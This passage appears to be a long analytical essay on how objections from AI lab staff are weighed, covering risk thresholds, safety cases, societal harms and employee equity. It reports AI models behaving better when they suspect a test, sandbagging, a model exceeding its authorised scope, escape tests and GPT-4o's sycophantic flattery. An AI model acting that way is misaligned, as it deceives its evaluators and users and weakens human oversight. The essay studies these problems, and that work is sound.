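| Record of disagreement | The advisory group's decisions and reasoning | Internal feedback, which goes to the board and trust | Not mentioned in the 2025 summary |

On paper, Anthropic gives a critic the clearest route to the directors, while OpenAI states more explicitly that the directors can reverse a launch. Employees of all three companies may know of other routes, and a good manager can take a concern to the chief executive without any procedure.

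### What an objection needs to win or lose

Fixing a threshold before the test stops either side from choosing the standard after seeing the score, but they can still argue over the result unless the lab also decides how to treat uncertainty. Suppose the threshold is 20% and a model completes 7 of 40 tasks, or 17.5%. With so few tasks, that result is consistent with a true success rate from about 9% to 32%. The model passes if the lab has agreed that the score must be below 20%, but fails if it has agreed that the whole range must be. If the lab hasn't chosen a rule, people who want to launch can cite the score and people who want to wait can cite the range. Even 400 tasks with the same success rate would leave a range of about 14% to 22%, which still includes the 20% threshold.

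OpenAI sets its indicative thresholds in advance but makes a "holistic judgment" about all the evidence. Anthropic stopped relying on prespecified evaluations in October 2024. It argued that they could miss new risks or prompt warnings too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand.

Those are good reasons. A rigid rule would also hurt an evaluator who had found a danger that the agreed test didn't measure. But when a leader judges all the evidence together, it is hard for a model to fail, because the leader can always give more weight to the reassuring part. A lab could keep some flexibility by letting staff choose new tests for each model, as long as they write down what each result would mean before running them. Medical researchers do something similar when they register the main outcome of a drug trial before it starts.

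Colleagues also need to see the results in enough detail to find mistakes. Until July 2026, Anthropic promised in its policy to give fully unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises them to at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version to the rest. Anthropic said that some information important to the risk assessment was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. Two hundred readers are enough for a serious argument if some of them had no part in the tests. But even an unredacted report is a summary and may leave out the individual test runs.

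A written answer is most useful if it commits the lab to something. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions that might invalidate that justification. If the company had accepted a risk because the model lost track of any task longer than a day, an employee who later saw it work unaided for a week could cite that reasoning instead of having to argue the whole case again.

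An evaluator also needs to know whom to persuade. After OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model in August 2026, TNW noted that the company hadn't said who made the decision, and that no single team had the whole picture now that OpenAI had dispersed its preparedness staff. The new arrangement could still help an evaluator with a narrow concern, since a named leader is now responsible for cybersecurity risk, for example. It would help less with a concern that falls between two leaders' areas.

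Anthropic names its decision-makers, but one of them, the Responsible Scaling Officer, approves development and deployment decisions, interprets the Responsible Scaling Policy when its meaning is unclear, and proposes changes to it. Lawrence Mulloy had a similar mix of powers at NASA before the Challenger accident.

### When the model recognises the test

Some models can tell that they are being tested, and may behave better because of it. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the model said it suspected a test in about 13% of transcripts from one set of automated tests. When researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with this suspicion, the model misbehaved more in some cases.

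A low rate of bad behaviour then has at least two explanations. The model may be safe, or it may behave well only when it detects a test. Suppose a lab sets a limit of 2%, and a model breaks a rule in 10 of 1,000 test runs. Its rate is 1%, so it appears to pass. But in 400 of the runs the model wrote that it might be in a test, and all ten violations came from the other 600, where the rate was 1.7%. If it also detected the test in another 400 runs without writing so, and broke no rules in them, the rate in the remaining 200 was 5%, which is over the limit.

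The transcripts don't show the number of silent recognitions, so an executive who wants to launch can choose 1% and an evaluator who wants to delay can choose 5% without either of them lying. The outcome may then depend on who has more authority or which answer fits the schedule.

OpenAI's framework offers a way to limit this freedom. If a model is *sandbagging*, which means deliberately underperforming on a test of dangerous abilities, staff must either draw out its full ability or assume a cautious upper limit for it. A lab could treat suspiciously good behaviour the same way and use the 5%. It would then sometimes hold back a safe model. A pessimistic evaluator could also make almost any model fail by assuming enough silent recognitions, so the lab would have to agree beforehand on how to estimate them.

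Anthropic faced a related problem with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It concluded that the model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised to write a report on sabotage risk for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so it published one for Opus 4.6. Even if Anthropic was wrong about the threshold, its staff didn't have to prove that to get the risk of sabotage examined.

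OpenAI has gone further in some cases, treating models as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. In August 2026, it decided that Astra might have reached its Critical level for cybersecurity, which covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. It required extra monitoring whenever the model used tools and kept many projects involving Astra on hold until they met stricter security rules. After further tests, it concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

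This rule makes an objector's task much easier than the Challenger engineers' was, because she only needs to show that the evidence doesn't rule out the danger. But it only helps if leaders apply it when it is inconvenient, and *Frontier Governance Framework* describes it as an example of past caution rather than a promise for every model.

### Tests that have to finish by launch day

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. Two months later, The Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week, and had invited staff to a launch party before testing began. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams. The tests may well have been adequate for that model, and nobody has shown that it caused a catastrophe. But a week left little time to repeat a doubtful test, and anyone who wanted to repeat one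 would have been arguing to delay a launch that the whole company expected.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test its latest models, down from months. A person who tested GPT-4, an earlier model, said testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had become more efficient, partly through automation. Both newspapers relied heavily on unnamed sources, so outsiders can't check how typical those experiences were.

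In its framework, updated the same month, OpenAI argues that it needs automated tests to keep up with its more frequent model releases, along with occasional deeper studies to check that the quick tests still work. An automated test can also be better than a slow one if it covers more cases or if staff can rerun it after every change.

Automation saves less time when someone disputes the result. A computer might produce 10,000 transcripts in an afternoon, but five people who each read 100 a day would need 20 days to read them all. They could read a sample or have another model do the reading, but a colleague might object to either choice. Automation can't do much to speed up some of the deeper studies, such as laboratory tests of whether a model helps people handle pathogens.

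Testing too often can also make evaluations rushed. Anthropic's original policy required a new round of evaluations every three months, and in 2024 the company finished one three days late. It said its teams had used the extra days to improve how they drew out the model's abilities. Anthropic counted the delay as a breach and then lengthened the interval to six months, because frequent deadlines had left too little time for thorough tests and better methods. An evaluator who wants to rerun a weak test would probably prefer the longer interval, provided that the company doesn't release a much more capable model in the meantime, though a critic could object that Anthropic relaxed a rule it had just broken.

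### Disagreement that outsiders can read

In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its models, chiefly Claude Opus 4, would secretly act against the company's interests in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. It judged the risk very low but not negligible. Alongside the report it published a critique by its Alignment Stress-Testing team, whose job is to look for weaknesses in safety arguments. METR also published a review. Both groups agreed with the overall conclusion but criticised parts of the reasoning.

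Few companies publish their own employees' critiques of their safety arguments. Doing so shows readers which parts of the case colleagues found weak, and makes it harder for managers to claim later that everyone was satisfied. But Opus 4 had been on sale since May, so neither review could affect its release. Publishing was also fairly easy for Anthropic because the critics accepted its main conclusion. The company's openness would be tested more if the stress-testing team thought the risk was high.

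Under the current policy, staff criticism of a Risk Report goes to the leaders who approve the report and then to the board and trust, but Anthropic doesn't have to publish the criticism. Anthropic must get an outside review if a report covers a model that can automate AI research and leaves out information that a reasonable outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The trust can also request a review. Otherwise, Anthropic says only that it will work towards regular outside reviews.

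Labs have some reason to keep internal criticism private, since staff may write more bluntly if they don't expect the press to publish their comments. A lab could still publish a short summary of the main disagreements and its answers without naming anyone. Outsiders can also offer criticism. ITPro reported that Transluce, one of the four assessors now working with OpenAI, will look for gaps in the company's alignment evaluations.

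### A release that OpenAI called off

OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to launch GPT-6.1 Astra and had planned to release it in October 2026. In late September, the company shelved the release because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported, citing The Wall Street Journal.

The result was probably easier to act on than most results. The testers had presumably told the model what it was allowed to do and could check whether it had gone further. After the attack on Hugging Face, nobody at OpenAI could easily dismiss the risk of a model exceeding its limits as theoretical, and another such incident would have seriously harmed the company.

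It isn't clear whether anyone at OpenAI argued for releasing the model anyway, or how close the decision was.

### Rules that the lab can rewrite

An employee can appeal to a written rule only while it is in force. Anthropic's earlier policy committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that commitment with public goals that Anthropic expects to meet and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone.

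Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If Anthropic paused while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It had also found capability thresholds "far more ambiguous" than expected, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*.

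A promise that leaders would abandon under pressure gives staff false confidence, so it may be more honest to drop it early and explain why. GovAI also saw some value in the new reports, where Anthropic can say publicly that the industry's overall risk is unacceptable even when it decides to proceed. Anthropic says it remains free to pause for any reason.

But the change weakened the position of an employee who thinks a model's safeguards are inadequate. Under the old policy, she could argue that the company had promised not to proceed. Now her managers can agree with her about the safeguards and still say that the world would be less safe if only Anthropic stopped. Anthropic promises to delay a model capable of automating AI research if it can't make a strong case for safety, provided there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. She would need to know what rival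 labs are building in secret to rely on that promise. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to apply such commitments with certainty.

OpenAI has a similar exception. It may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection, but only if it rigorously confirms this, publicly admits the change, judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remains more protective than the rival. An objector can at least dispute whether OpenAI has met each of these conditions.

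Smaller revisions can also settle an argument. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed a security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic said the main danger was many people getting access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through users defeating its safeguards than through theft. That may be right, but if an employee had been arguing that week that the company wasn't ready to stop an insider, the revision would have ended the argument by removing the requirement.

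Anthropic also revised its threshold for automated AI research twice in the five months after version 3.0. The July revision clarified that a model would not cross the threshold merely because it made progress much faster than it would otherwise have been, if the overall pace was steady or slowing. The company said the issue had come up in discussion, so somebody's objection may have prompted the change. Anthropic lists its revisions and publishes each new version no later than the day it takes effect, so staff and outsiders can see what has changed.

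OpenAI's safety rules did not keep up with its models. In April 2025 the company expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the document on 18 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the Critical level. The existing framework required OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards, but left the company to write the standard it would then have to meet. OpenAI did pause some work and add strict controls, but staff had no standard agreed before the crisis for judging whether those controls were enough.

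Labs have to revise their rules, because nobody can foresee what the next model will do. But they could promise to judge an objection under the rules in force when someone raised it, unless the new rules are stricter. If leaders needed an exception, they would have to sign it and give their reasons, so the person who objected would know that her objection failed because the rule changed.

### A safety case before training continues

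On 28 September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI would apply the idea earlier, during training, which makes sense because the harm in the Hugging Face incident came before release.

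A safety case would give staff specific claims to challenge. Its main claim might be that a training run can't harm anyone outside the lab, because the model has no route to the internet, monitors would detect an attempt to find one, and staff could stop the run in time. Each of these three reasons needs evidence. OpenAI tests the first partly by having teams of its strongest models try to escape. An evaluator could object that the run is meant to produce a stronger model than any of those, so their failure doesn't prove the new one would fail. The company would then have to find better evidence or show that the other protections would be enough even if the model could reach the internet.

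OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because models develop new and complicated behaviour as they become more capable. By November, OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements were slowing releases.

Even in an established industry, a safety case can fail if the people writing it have already decided on its conclusion. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed serious hazards. They had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, so they treated the work largely as paperwork. An AI lab would be making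 the same mistake if it started with a restart date and wrote the safety case to fit.

Someone who doesn't need the training run to continue should therefore look for flaws in the safety case before the company accepts it. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group "may" review decisions about moving a model from one stage to the next. An employee who found a flaw in a safety case would be in a stronger position if the group had to review the case and answer her before training resumed.

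## Why do concerns about societal harms take a different path?

An evaluator testing for dangerous abilities often has a threshold to cite or a named person who must respond. An employee who worries about how a chatbot affects people's jobs, friendships or political opinions rarely has either, so she can argue for months without anyone having to decide.

OpenAI had this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Before the launch, some expert testers said that the new version "felt" slightly off, but it did well in automated tests, and the small share of users given it in a trial seemed to like it. OpenAI launched the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later, after users noticed that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, behaviour that researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI later called the launch the wrong decision and acknowledged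 that it had no launch test for sycophancy.

The testers had raised their concern before the launch, with people who could have delayed it. They lost the argument because they had no figures to support their impression. The people who wanted to launch did have figures, although these mostly showed that users enjoyed the flattery.

### Why there is rarely a threshold

Evaluators can find out whether a model can help make a weapon by studying the model by itself, but to learn whether a chatbot makes people lonelier, they need to know how lonely the same people would have been without it. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed possible signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to it. Some were surely lonely beforehand, and the chatbot may have helped some of them, so a product manager can't tell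 from the figure alone what to change.

An effect can also be too small for a trial to detect and still harm many people. Suppose 20% of people would feel lonely without a chatbot and 21% with one. Among 100 million users, that would be a million more lonely people, but researchers would need roughly 25,000 people in each group of a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

In 2025 the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published a four-week trial with just under 1,000 people. Those who used ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation and whether people typed or spoke, but not how much they used ChatGPT, so lonely people may simply have chatted more.

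Responsibility is also hard to assign. If a translator loses her job, her employer made the decision, several labs sell models that could have replaced her, and the lab whose model her employer chose can truthfully say she might have lost the job anyway. A lab also has more to lose by acting on societal harms. Refusing to help someone grow a pathogen costs it almost no revenue, but customers may be paying partly for the warm manner that keeps them talking.

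### Finding someone to own the problem

Metcalf, Moss and boyd studied these difficulties years before ChatGPT existed. Their 2019 paper, *Owning Ethics*, draws on their fieldwork and 17 interviews, mostly with people whose jobs at large companies included responsibility for ethics. Many interviewees struggled to say how their company defined ethics or which department should handle it, since the legal, policy, research and product design teams all had some claim to it.

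Metcalf and colleagues contrasted these companies with NASA, which had at least defined the risks it considered intolerable, such as loss of life or of a mission. Technology companies had not formally defined which social institutions they must not break. AI labs have since written down some limits, but mainly for catastrophes. An employee who thinks a chatbot is damaging public debate still usually can't point to a limit it has exceeded.

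Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019 for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020). Eleven of them were volunteering for responsible AI work outside their official jobs, and 14 were doing it without a team. One recalled that raising algorithmic fairness led colleagues to ask, "Whose job is this?" In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in a model being prepared for release.

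Most of these organisations acted only under outside pressure, usually from the press or regulators. Some staff learned to use this by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. This tactic works best for harms that make a good news story, unlike a slight increase in loneliness across millions of users.

The largest labs now pay people to study societal harms, so fewer people should have to do this work in their spare time. But a lab can assign someone to study a harm without making anyone responsible for deciding what to do about it.

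### Launches and metrics

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), the lead author interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics workers at technology companies. They generally described their colleagues as friendly and willing to help, but they met resistance when their advice might delay a launch. One woman recalled teams telling her, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch."

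Product teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained a model, when large changes were expensive. Several interviewees had better experiences when teams consulted them while still choosing what to build. In dangerous-capability testing, evaluators need a trained model before they can measure much. But someone who knows about a planned product and expects it to encourage dependence can object to the design months before there is anything to test.

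Product teams may also not know that their company has a responsible-AI team. Ali and colleagues asked ten product managers they knew at large technology firms whether their company had one. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team. Replies from six acquaintances are far too few for an estimate, but they are consistent with the interviews.

Engineers were often willing to act if someone gave them a number. One ethics worker recommended tools for checking how well a model worked for different groups of people, and engineers replied, "What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?" Often nobody could tell them. More data wouldn't have settled the threshold, because it depends partly on how much worse it is acceptable for a product to work for one group if it helps everyone to some extent.

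A doctoral student who had interned at a company that made its money from engagement described a much harder standard. To get the company to slow the spread of content on its platform, his team had to show that doing nothing would lose it more money than acting would. He never saw anyone produce evidence that concrete. The Challenger engineers also had to prove that a danger was real, but they didn't have to prove that ignoring it would lose money.

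Rakova and colleagues heard that misleading metrics could be worse than no metrics. Some product staff had to measure their work by clicks, new users or the share of customers who left, which could make a successful intervention look like a failure. For example, if a researcher gets a chatbot to encourage lonely users to call a friend, those users may spend less time on the product, and her manager may see only the drop in usage.

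Both studies relied on volunteers, and neither could show how common the problems were. Ali's team approached more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice, so some of the people with the worst experiences may be missing. The interviews also took place before most of the growth of today's labs. But Ali's interviewees, one of whom had three bosses during a three-month internship, described problems similar to Robinson's complaint about the pace of OpenAI's launches and Campbell's about its reorganisations.

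### From a faulty number to the business model

The path a concern takes seems to depend more on how much it threatens the company's plans than on whether it counts as "ethics". For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 people in 2022, most of them working software engineers, and interviewed 21 of them. The survey asked about any ethical concern respondents had had with a system, which let the researchers compare small faults with objections to a whole industry.

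One engineer noticed a problem in software that simulated construction cranes. His employer, already nervous about crane accidents, investigated thoroughly and found a data-entry error. He later objected when a client wanted to round down property coordinates, which would have denied some owners insurance. He proposed a third answer for borderline cases, "maybe need to check further". The client said she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit.

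Another engineer worked for a payday lender and objected to payday lending. He saw no point in telling the founders, because "you're actually asking to shut down the business". Widder and colleagues found that such concerns were harder to resolve than concerns about bugs. Their participants chose to take part, so the study can't show how often engineers have either kind of concern.

Everyone at an AI lab wants to fix a chatbot that gives a suicidal teenager dangerous advice, but when a chatbot is so agreeable that people prefer it to their friends, that is partly a feature. An employee who thinks nobody should sell artificial companionship is in roughly the same position as an engineer at a payday lender who objects to payday lending. She may get further by narrowing her concern to one behaviour that the product team could change, but then the lab doesn't discuss whether artificial companionship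 should be sold at all.

Some of Ali's interviewees did this deliberately. One rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and told them she was there to help make a better product. This approach works when a harm also makes the product worse, such as when a system fails for some customers. It would have worked badly against GPT-4o's flattery, which many users liked.

Newer research gives some reason to think that the problem has outlasted the companies in the older studies, though it covers software developers in general more than AI labs. Miklian and Hoelscher (2025), in *A New Digital Divide?*, surveyed developers in Silicon Valley, who reported ethical dilemmas and pressure from above. According to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), over half of the 421 respondents had regretted the social impact of a project at their current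 company, and 74% would build a feature that restricted certain freedoms. The second figure is hard to interpret because the article's example is a security tool that monitors citizens, which some developers may think is justified.

### Is the debate harder, or only less formal?

An informal process has advantages. An employee can raise a concern without an approved test, and she can take it to whoever seems most likely to listen. One of Metcalf's interviewees found that the absence of regulation made ethics work easier to organise. Rakova and colleagues cite research on corporate privacy which found that vague laws gave a company's own privacy experts more power, because managers needed their judgement. A precise threshold for dependence might be so lenient that it ended a useful argument. Metcalf and colleagues warned that a completed checklist can create the illusion that a company has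 dealt with ethics.

But an informal process depends heavily on who is involved. Ali's interviewees got results by finding allies and learning who had influence on each team, and they sometimes gave up on teams that weren't interested. Two products with the same flaw could be treated differently because one had a more sympathetic manager. When a manager said no, interviewees often had no one else to take the concern to.

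Talking more won't necessarily help. In *Power and Play* (2024), three corporate teams and one activist team played a game that prompted them to discuss AI ethics. Power within the group and people's ideas about what was in scope affected who was willing to criticise. The researchers thought such games were unlikely to lead directly to product changes because the situations were hypothetical.

Concerns about societal harm seem easier to start discussing than concerns about a failed test, but harder to bring to a decision. A lab could make a decision easier to reach without having to score harms such as loneliness. At a few companies in Ali's study, staff had to assess a product's likely impact at the start of development, and a committee had to approve any sensitive use. The committee's judgement may be subjective, but the product team can't proceed until the committee decides.

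At a workshop held by Rakova and colleagues, several groups wanted to go further and let people at many levels veto an AI system without being overruled. For harms that nobody can measure, this would let any committed opponent of a product stop it. Employees' values may also differ from those of the people they hope to protect. Selling and Strimling (2026), in *Shaping AI from within*, found that AI developers' values and political leanings differ significantly from the wider public's. That is a reason to consult users and outside experts as well as staff, and to be wary of treating a lab's internal consensus as society's.

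### Three disputes that ended in departures

In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, wrote a paper with colleagues and outside academics about the environmental impact and biases of ever larger language models. Google's managers told her to withdraw it or remove the names of its Google authors. She asked who had objected, set conditions for staying, and said that if Google did not meet them, she would agree on a date to leave. Google told her it was accepting her resignation immediately. She says Google fired her, and Widder's *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) also describes her departure as a firing.

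Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that the authors had submitted the paper for internal review only a day before its deadline and that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru's colleagues replied that Google often approved papers submitted that late. If Dean was right about the missing research, the usual remedy would have been to ask the authors to discuss it. Google's chief executive apologised for the doubts that Gebru's departure had raised among staff. The authors published the paper in 2021.

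Many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed mentioned Gebru, a Black woman, as evidence of the risk that people from marginalised groups take in this field. Whatever Google's managers intended, the dispute led ethics workers elsewhere to conclude that objecting was risky.

Tom Cunningham was an economist at OpenAI, where he co-authored research on how people use ChatGPT, according to METR's *Tom Cunningham*. He left in September 2025 and now works at METR. WIRED's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* reports that his farewell message described a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as a de facto advocacy arm for the company. Four people told the magazine that a perceived retreat from publishing research on AI's possible negative effects on the economy had contributed to at least two departures from the economics team.

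Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered in a memo to staff, arguing that a company that puts AI into the world has to take responsibility for the outcomes and help solve problems as well as describe them. OpenAI also told WIRED that it had hired a chief economist and widened its economic research to cover AI's uses, benefits and effects on society.

Kwon's argument is a fair reason for the company to do more than publish bad news. It is a weaker reason to delay publishing it, since outsiders could start working on a problem before OpenAI had a solution. The argument also resembles one of the unspoken rules Detert and Edmondson found, that nobody should raise a problem without offering a solution. Outsiders haven't seen the work the economists reportedly struggled to publish, so they can't tell whether it was alarming and sound or just not very good.

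Zoë Hitzig resigned in February 2026 over OpenAI's introduction of ads in ChatGPT, although she didn't consider advertising wrong in itself and accepted that models are expensive to run. She had spent two years at the company helping to shape how it built and priced its models and guiding its safety policies, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026).

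People had told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs. Hitzig thought that using this "archive of human candor" for advertising risked manipulating them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*. OpenAI had promised to label the ads, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers and never sell users' data to advertisers. Hitzig expected the first ads to follow those rules but doubted that later ones would, because advertising revenue would give the company a growing reason to weaken the rules.

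OpenAI argues that ads pay for access for people who can't afford a subscription. Sam Altman made a similar point that month in response to Anthropic's television commercials mocking ads in chatbots. He said Anthropic "serves an expensive product to rich people" and called the commercials "clearly dishonest", according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI is hoppin' mad about Anthropic's new Super Bowl TV ads* (2026). Free access is a real benefit. Hitzig's prediction was about incentives, so no test on launch day could have settled it. A lab could still have agreed with her on what would count as a broken promise and who outside the advertising business would check. Anthropic's campaign also shows that a worry about societal harm can have commercial backing, at least at a competitor that doesn't sell ads.

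### Research that labs did publish

Labs do publish some uncomfortable findings about their own products. In January 2026, Anthropic researchers and academic co-authors published a study of 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot, Claude. They looked for *disempowerment potential*, meaning signs that a conversation could lead someone to a distorted view of reality, to value judgements that weren't really their own, or to actions at odds with their values. An AI model classified the conversations so people didn't have to read them.

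The most common severe problem, a potential to distort someone's view of reality, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and other personal matters, and they had risen over time. Users tended to rate conversations with this potential more favourably than others. Anthropic published that finding even though it is awkward for a company that uses customers' approval to improve its product.

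The study used only the text of conversations to measure the potential for harm, so it couldn't show how many people were worse off afterwards. The model that classified the conversations could also have misread some of them. Even so, a researcher who suspects that a chatbot is too agreeable now has a definition, a baseline rate and a trend to cite, which the people who tested GPT-4o didn't have.

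Several things probably made publication easier. Anthropic has a team that studies societal impacts, and its reputation depends partly on candour about risk. The severe cases were rare, other companies' chatbots probably have similar problems, and the results didn't help anyone misuse a model. The paper also didn't require Anthropic to give up a source of revenue by a particular date. Cunningham's team reportedly had trouble publishing research on lost jobs, a subject that could influence regulation and how customers see the whole technology. The two cases differ in both company and subject, so comparing them can't show which mattered more.

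Product changes that followed the study are harder to find. Anthropic suggested that safeguards could look for patterns across a user's conversations instead of checking each exchange separately, but it didn't announce a specific change to Claude with the results. Mrinank Sharma, the study's lead author, resigned less than two weeks after it appeared.

When OpenAI published its figures on emotional attachment in October 2025, it also reported that it had worked with more than 170 mental-health experts to revise ChatGPT's responses. By its own measurements, the new version gave 65–80% fewer unsatisfactory answers in several kinds of sensitive conversation. OpenAI also said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests before future releases. This put staff worried about dependence in a position much closer to the cyber evaluator's, because someone would have to run a test and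 they could argue over the result.

Two months earlier, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide had sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. The company was already working on the problem, but the lawsuit and publicity gave it a strong reason to act. The order of events fits what Rakova's interviewees said about their employers six years earlier.

### Do catastrophic risks crowd out present harms?

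Some critics think that talk of future catastrophes draws attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Rakova and colleagues mentioned this worry in 2020, well before today's labs dominated the subject. Inside a lab, work on catastrophic risks and work on present harms compete for time. A researcher who spends a month testing whether a model can help with pathogens can't spend it studying loneliness, and a launch meeting has limited time for objections. When a safety framework requires tests for catastrophic risks and leaves other harms to policy teams, a busy executive will deal with the required tests first.

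Public attention seems less limited than this suggests. In experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk from AI didn't make participants less worried about immediate harms. But people can worry about both without the extra staff a lab would need to work on both. No lab has published how it divides its staff and computing between catastrophic and everyday harms, so outsiders can't measure how much work on one displaces work on the other.

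People who want the two groups to cooperate reply that both need many of the same things, such as access to unreleased models and to records of how people use the released ones. Both also study some of the same behaviour. A model that tells users what they want to hear can encourage a lonely person's delusions, and it could also mislead an evaluator who asks whether it is safe.

They also lose influence in similar ways. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* recounts that Microsoft defended laying off an AI ethics team by saying it had moved individual workers into the product teams. OpenAI later said something similar about its catastrophic-risk staff. In both cases, specialists lost colleagues who might have backed their objections.

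Competition between safety evaluations and research on societal harms is therefore most plausible over budgets and much less plausible over procedure. If a lab paid for a large trial on loneliness, it might have to postpone a biology study. But if it required product leaders to answer written objections before a launch, the evaluator with a doubtful cyber score and the researcher with forty worrying conversations could both use the rule, competing only for some of the product leader's time.

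## How do money, status and bargaining power affect what staff say?

AI labs pay many employees partly in shares, so the people who test a model often own part of the company that wants to sell it. They also care what their colleagues think of them, and many believe that if their lab holds back, a less careful one will take the lead. All of this discourages objections. But labs compete hard for skilled staff, who have occasionally acted together and made a company change its plans.

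### What employees own

Lab staff often hold stock options, which let them buy shares at a price fixed on the day they receive the options, however much the shares are worth later. Options usually vest over several years, so staff earn the right to use them in instalments and lose the rest if they leave early.

People holding Anthropic options had paper gains of $119 billion at the end of September 2026, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. Outsiders don't know how these gains are divided, but two firms have made estimates from models. Sacra, a research firm, estimated that about 2,800 current and former employees had at least $1 million in vested equity. Tiền Phong's *Mỹ* reported that Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, thought about 5,100 employees, or 96% of the workforce, held more than $1 million.

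How much employees gain from their equity depends more on when they joined than on what they do. Hill's chief executive said a junior employee who joined early should do better than a senior one who joined just before the IPO. Anthropic's equity therefore doesn't obviously reward model builders over evaluators, but it gives both a reason to want the company's value to rise.

### An illustration: 100,000 options

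A hypothetical evaluator joins Anthropic in November 2024 and receives options to buy 100,000 shares at $1.30 each, the average price for options the company granted that year. The share prices below are real. The first comes from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the second from IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, and the last two from The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

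| Date | Share price | Her gain before tax, vested or not |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $17.66 | $1.6 million |
| April 2026, when Anthropic arranged a sale for some holders | $25.91 | $2.5 million |
| 19 November 2026, offer price | $83.00 | $8.2 million |
| 19 November 2026, first trade | $111.50 | $11.0 million |

Suppose a quarter of her options vest after one year and the rest monthly over the next three, as with a grant to Anthropic's finance chief, and half have vested when the company goes public. If the company delays a launch because she objects, and the share price falls 2% from $83, her whole holding loses $166,000. If the company dismisses her, she loses the unvested half, worth about $4.1 million, though a rival would probably give her new equity. Dismissal would cost her about 25 times as much as the delay, so even a 5% chance of dismissal would be a larger expected loss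 than the fall in the share price.

But her vested half is also worth about $4.1 million, and she normally keeps it when she leaves. If she can sell a tenth of her 100,000 shares on the first day of trading, as Anthropic's staff could, she gets about $817,000 before tax. Many people could live on that for years while looking for another job. Equity can make her more independent once she can sell it, and the strongest pressure comes from the part that hasn't vested.

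Money may also change what an evaluator honestly believes. In an experiment published in 1995, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave people the file from a real accident lawsuit and asked them to predict what the judge had awarded. People assigned to argue for the injured man predicted higher awards than those assigned to argue against him, even though both groups read the same file and were paid for accurate guesses. The gap was smaller when people learned which side they were on only after reading the file. An evaluator who owns shares knows her stake before she sees any results, which is one more reason to decide beforehand what a result would mean.

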